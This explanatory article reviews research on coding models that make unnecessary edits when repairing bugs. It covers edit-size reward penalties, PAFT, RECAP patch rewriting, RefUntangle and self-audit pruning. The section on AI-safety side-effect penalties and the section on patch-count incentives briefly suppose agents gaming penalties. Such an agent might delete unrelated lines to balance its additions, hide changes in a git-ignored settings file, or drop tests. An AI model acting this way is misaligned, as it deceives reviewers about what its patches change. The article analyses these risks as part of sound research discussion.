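The survey that Goel and colleagues cite is too weak to support their claim that minimality prompts "barely help" on repositories. A better test would give one agent the same repository tasks with and without such a prompt. The paper's appendix includes prompts for an intervention that the researchers did not run.

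### Training with a penalty for excess edits

A prompt has to be repeated for every task, so Zhu and colleagues also tried to change the model's habits through training. They planted between one and ten bugs in each of 4,141 programs and trained Qwen3-4B to repair them. In the reinforcement learning version, the model writes 16 repairs for each program, and training makes the repairs with above-average rewards more likely. The reward for a repair $M$ depends on its excess edit distance $E(M)$:

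$$r(M) = \begin{cases} 0.1 - E(M) & \text{if } M \text{ passes the tests} \\ -0.2 & \text{if } M \text{ fails} \end{cases}$$

A passing repair that is as small as the known fix earns a reward of 0.1. At an excess of 0.3, the reward is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, the same as for a failure, and any larger excess scores worse than failing. For example, if a 100-token function needs one token replaced, a model that makes this fix can add at most 43 surplus tokens and still score above a failure. A passing repair with GPT-5.4's average excess of 0.39 would get −0.29.

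This reward can rank a working program below a broken one. The risk is small here because every program has a tiny fix, so the model can learn to make edits that are both correct and short. On a task with several valid designs, the same reward could train a model to fail rather than produce a correct solution much longer than the reference.

Zhu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with three other methods. Supervised training teaches the model to copy the known fixes, and a variant teaches it to copy the smallest of its own passing repairs. Preference training teaches it to favour the smaller of two of its passing repairs. The table shows results for the types of bug used in training and for 20 new types. The last column shows the change in score on LiveCodeBench, a test of general coding ability on which the model scored 32.6% before this training.

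| Training method | Pass rate, familiar bugs | Pass rate, new bugs | Excess, new bugs | General coding, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, known fixes | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 |
| Supervised, own smallest repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 |
| Preference | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 |
| Reinforcement | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 |

Training the model to copy known fixes taught it to reverse particular kinds of bug, and it did badly on others. It made very few excess edits on new bugs, but that measure includes only the minority it fixed. Preference training and reinforcement training had nearly the same pass rate on new bugs, but reinforcement training left about half as much excess editing and didn't harm general coding.

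Training on Python programs also reduced excess editing on real Java bugs in Defects4J. A 14-billion-parameter model's excess fell from 0.105 to 0.074, while its pass rate barely changed (14.9% before training and 14.5% after).

### Rewarding only correctness makes edits larger

The edit penalty matters because training for correctness alone can make over-editing worse. Ke and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with and without this penalty. In the table, a repair is "small" if it changes no more lines than the reference fix.

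| Reward | Python, passes | Python, passes and is small | Verilog, passes | Verilog, passes and is small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Correctness with an edit penalty | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

With the correctness reward, the model fixed more Verilog programs but rewrote most of them. The penalty almost eliminated these rewrites without lowering the pass rate. If companies train their coding models mainly to pass tests, that training could be one cause of the over-editing seen in commercial models.

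PRepair, the method from Ke and colleagues, penalizes large edits much more lightly than the reward used by Zhu and colleagues. In its best Python setting, the penalty applies only if at least 80% of the model's attempts at a program are correct. It subtracts at most 0.05 from a reward of 1, so a large correct repair always scores far above a failed one. The penalty compares each correct repair with the model's other correct repairs of the same program, so training doesn't require a known smallest fix.

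When Ke and colleagues strengthened the penalty by raising the maximum deduction from 0.05 to 0.25, the Python pass rate fell from 91.2% to 88.8%, and the share of small correct repairs also fell. The penalty may also make a model's attempts more alike. For a 3-billion-parameter version, the chance that at least one of ten Python attempts passed was 81.1% with the penalty and 88.4% with the correctness reward alone.

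### Teaching a model what to copy

Supervised training can work better if it shows the model which code to leave alone. PAFT, a method from Yang and colleagues, compares each faulty program with its corrected version to find the tokens that appear in both. During training, mistakes on these shared tokens count double, so the model learns to copy them.

In one Defects4J bug, a loop stops at the first unsuitable option instead of skipping it. The fix is to replace `break` with `continue`. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B made this change after ordinary supervised training but also added a check for missing text, whereas after PAFT it changed only the one word.

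Across Defects4J, PAFT raised this model's pass rate from the 6.1% achieved with ordinary supervised training to 10.1%, and reduced the average edit from 94 to 81 characters. PAFT also changes the order of the training examples and trains on the prompt as well as the answer. With those changes held constant, double weight raised the pass rate from 8.3% to 10.1% and cut the average edit from 111 to 81 characters. Quadruple weight did worse than double weight on both measures, probably because the model learned too little about the tokens it had to change.

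The choice of measure matters when patch size becomes a training target. Yang and colleagues had three computer science PhDs choose between two passing patches at a time. Where the size measures disagreed, edit distance in characters matched the reviewers' choices well, while the number of changed lines matched them little more often than chance. The reviewers were instructed to avoid unnecessary modifications, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer small patches without that instruction.

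The models in these three training studies had 3 to 14 billion parameters and repaired single functions or files. The results are good evidence that training can reduce unnecessary edits in such repairs, but they don't show that it would do so for an agent that explores a repository and edits several files.

### Similar penalties in AI safety

AI safety researchers have studied a broader version of this problem. An agent pursuing its assigned goal may damage things its designer forgot to mention, so researchers subtract a penalty for side effects from the agent's reward. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) compares the result of the agent's actions with what would have happened if it had done nothing, and counts the situations that the agent has made harder to reach. Breaking a vase incurs a penalty because the agent can't restore it. *Conservative Agency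 via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) instead tries to preserve the agent's ability to pursue other goals. As *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains, that penalty compares each action with a baseline action and counts gains in ability as well as losses. Zhu and colleagues use the faulty program as the baseline, make an allowance for the known fix, and count tokens. Unlike a token count, a penalty based on lost abilities could catch the short discount fix that accepts every code, but only if someone had thought to include the ability to reject invented codes.

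Any of these penalties can create bad incentives. If a model can fix a bug only by rewriting most of a function, the reward from Zhu and colleagues favours returning the function unchanged. The 2018 paper also warns of offsetting, where an agent undoes its own useful effects to get back to the baseline, and of penalties that ignore the magnitude of the damage. Patch counts could cause similar problems. An agent penalised for net growth could delete unrelated lines to balance the ones it adds, and one penalised for each edited file could rewrite a file it had already touched without further penalty. Either agent could also hide a change in a settings file that git ignores. The edit-training studies don't report any of this behaviour, but their models repaired isolated code and had little opportunity for it.

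### Rewriting a patch after the agent finishes

Retraining the large models behind leading agents is expensive, so Luo and colleagues built RECAP, which rewrites an agent's finished patch. A smaller model, Qwen 3.5 with 27 billion parameters, writes a more concise patch from the issue, the relevant code and the original patch. To train it, they mainly had GPT-5.2 inflate concise developer patches, then taught the smaller model to recover the originals.

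RECAP has three modes:

- **Unconditional:** rewrite every patch.
- **Judge-guided:** let a language model decide. It sends patches that look wrong for rewriting, leaves concise ones alone, and sends a long but correct patch only if the risk seems low.
- **Test-guided:** rewrite every patch, but restore the original if the new version fails the tests.

Luo and colleagues applied RECAP and four alternatives to the patches that four systems produced on SWE-bench Verified. One alternative prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to shorten each patch, and another used Atomizer, the untangling method, to extract the fix. PRepair and AdaPatcher, which trains a model to prefer small repairs, wrote patches from scratch. The table shows how many resolved tasks each method gained or lost. The last column gives the average difference in changed lines from the developers' patches. Before any rewriting, this difference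 was +242%.

| Method | Agentless | SWE-agent | Moatless | OpenHands | Changed lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −39 | −30 | −44 | −29 | +18% |
| AdaPatcher | −50 | −62 | −89 | −83 | +106% |
| PRepair | −49 | −78 | −102 | −95 | +156% |
| Atomizer | −160 | −217 | −202 | −195 | +294% |
| RECAP, unconditional | +4 | +24 | −4 | +4 | +4% |
| RECAP, judge-guided | +11 | +22 | −6 | +6 | +10% |
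| RECAP, test-guided | +26 | +42 | +24 | +23 | +19% |

Prompting shrank these repository patches, which is further reason not to conclude from the survey that instructions have no effect. But each system also lost between 29 and 44 tasks when prompted this way. AdaPatcher and PRepair, which were designed for single functions, lost more.

RECAP changed the number of successful patches only slightly overall, but it broke many that had worked. In unconditional mode, it broke 19 to 28 successful patches per system (5% to 11% of them) and repaired 23 to 43 failed ones.

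RECAP's model is given the issue and can change the fix, so it is making a second attempt at the task. For some of the repaired patches, this is a simpler explanation than Luo and colleagues' interpretation that verbosity itself causes failures. RECAP repaired 31 patches from Agentless, whose patches were already close to the developers' in size and had little surplus to remove.

The test-guided results are a best case because this mode uses the benchmark's own tests to choose between the two versions, so it can't lose a resolved task and it keeps every successful second attempt. A team with a new bug usually has no tests that show whether the bug is fixed.

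Training a model to shorten patches also isn't enough to keep them correct. After supervised training alone, RECAP's model left an average of 276 tasks resolved per system, fewer than the 293 with no special training. Adding preference training raised this to 332. Luo and colleagues say the preference training taught the model not to cut too much, but the rejected examples were larger than the developer patches, so it isn't clear why the training had this effect.

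### Removing only the unneeded refactorings

RefUntangle, from Tian and colleagues, more narrowly targets unnecessary refactorings. The tool RefactoringMiner first lists the refactorings in a patch. A language model then labels each one as necessary or unnecessary for the issue, and as safe or unsafe. A safe refactoring doesn't introduce errors such as a call to a method that no longer exists. RefUntangle keeps necessary and safe refactorings, repairs necessary but unsafe ones, and removes the rest.

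Tian and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and editor. Each classified only about a third of the refactorings as necessary and safe. The share of patches that compiled rose from 19.8% to 29.6% with DeepSeek and from 18.9% to 47.0% with Gemini, but with each model, six patches that had compiled no longer did.

RefUntangle made far fewer patches correct. It resolved six more issues with DeepSeek and 16 more with Gemini, or 1.3% and 4.3% of the patches it refined. The test excluded patches that had already resolved their issue, so it shows that RefUntangle can fix some incorrect patches, but not how often it would break correct ones. A team would need to know this before using it on every patch.

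### Asking the agent to justify its edits

Goel and colleagues tested two ways to remove unneeded code from a patch without using the task tests. In a self-audit, the model must justify each hunk of its own patch and drops those it can't justify. In test-based pruning, the software reverts one block at a time and leaves it out if the tests available to the agent still pass. Because removed blocks stay out while later ones are tested, the software doesn't delete both of two redundant checks.

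They scored both methods on SWE-bench Verified with their stronger oracle, which adds behavioural probes to the task tests.

| Method | Share of dropped blocks that were unneeded | Share of unneeded blocks dropped | Patches that still resolve the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | 65.7% | 35.5% | 98.2% |
| Pruning with the agent's tests | 39.6% | 66.5% | 86.6% |
| Pruning with the agent's and existing tests | 46.3% | 67.3% | 89.1% |

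Pruning finds almost twice as large a share of the unneeded code as the self-audit, but it also breaks more patches. With both sets of tests, it dropped 863 blocks from 2,495 patches. About 400 of those blocks were unneeded, and about 270 patches stopped working. The self-audit covered 6,345 patches, correctly dropped about 810 blocks, and broke at most about 115 patches. Pruning could be used on only 37% of the patches in the study because the others had no suitable test command or failed an initial check.

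When pruning made a mistake, it usually removed behaviour that neither the agent's tests nor the project's existing tests check. In the self-audit, models with no tests to rely on did somewhat better at distinguishing blocks by their effect on behaviour. They dropped 40.5% of the unneeded blocks that made the program behave differently from the developer's version, but only 14.7% of those that didn't.

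The self-audit looks safe enough to use as a list of suggestions for a reviewer. Neither the self-audit nor the pruning is accurate enough to delete code unsupervised, because a third of the self-audit's deletions and over half of the pruning's deletions removed code that was needed according to the oracle.

Stopping the agent earlier wouldn't prevent much unneeded code, because most of it was already there when the agent's own tests first passed. Goel and colleagues examined each patch at that point. Of these early patches, 97.3% already resolved the task, and their average code necessity was 0.710, only slightly higher than the 0.700 of the final patches.

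### What might a smaller patch leave out?

A model rewarded for small patches may skip work that the owner wants. The web shop could lose out in at least four ways:

| Possible loss | Smaller patch | Larger patch the owner may prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated code | Paste the discount check into the gift card code | Move the check into a shared function and update its callers |
| Missing tests | Fix the lower-case bug | Fix the bug and add a 20-line test |
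| Missed refactoring | Add a sixth exception to a confusing function | Reorganise the function so that it needs no exceptions |
| Retained dead code | Skip an outdated 30-line rule with one new condition | Delete the rule |

Researchers have measured some drawbacks of making patches smaller, including failures on tasks that were previously solved and weaker general coding ability. Zhu and colleagues checked whether smaller edits make code harder to follow and found that added complexity mostly fell as excess editing fell. But none of these training or trimming studies measured whether its method increased any of the four losses in the table.

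Luo and colleagues inflated patches partly by repeating behaviour that the program already had, so RECAP trains its model to remove some duplicated code. They didn't measure whether this reduced duplication. A penalty on edit size alone could increase it, because copying five lines is often a smaller edit than reorganising the code that contains them.

RECAP is likely to make models drop tests. Its main training targets are developer patches from SWE-bench, which leave out changes to test files, and its inflation rules count comments that explain the fix as padding. Training a model to recover such patches encourages it to delete tests and explanatory comments. The tests agents add often catch bugs, so deleting them could let bugs through even though it makes the patch look better.

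RefUntangle's rules also remove refactorings that are unnecessary but safe, which made up between 12% and 17% of those its models assessed. A maintainer might have welcomed some of these. Tian and colleagues found that patches with refactorings that remove something, such as an unused parameter, had about 4.6 times the odds of resolving the issue, after accounting for other features of the patch and task. This is only an association, but it is a reason not to discourage all refactorings equally.

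Models tend to keep code they should delete even without a size penalty, and a penalty that counts deleted lines could strengthen this habit. The reward from Zhu and colleagues allows for deletions in the known fix, but PRepair's penalty doesn't use a known fix. If one attempt deletes the shop's 30-line rule and another skips it by adding a single condition, and both pass the tests, PRepair would reward the second more.

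Goel and colleagues recommend training future models on examples from which code that isn't needed to pass the tests has been removed. This could reduce over-editing, but much of the developers' own code isn't needed to pass the tests either. Models trained on these pruned examples could learn to leave out useful behaviour that no test checks.
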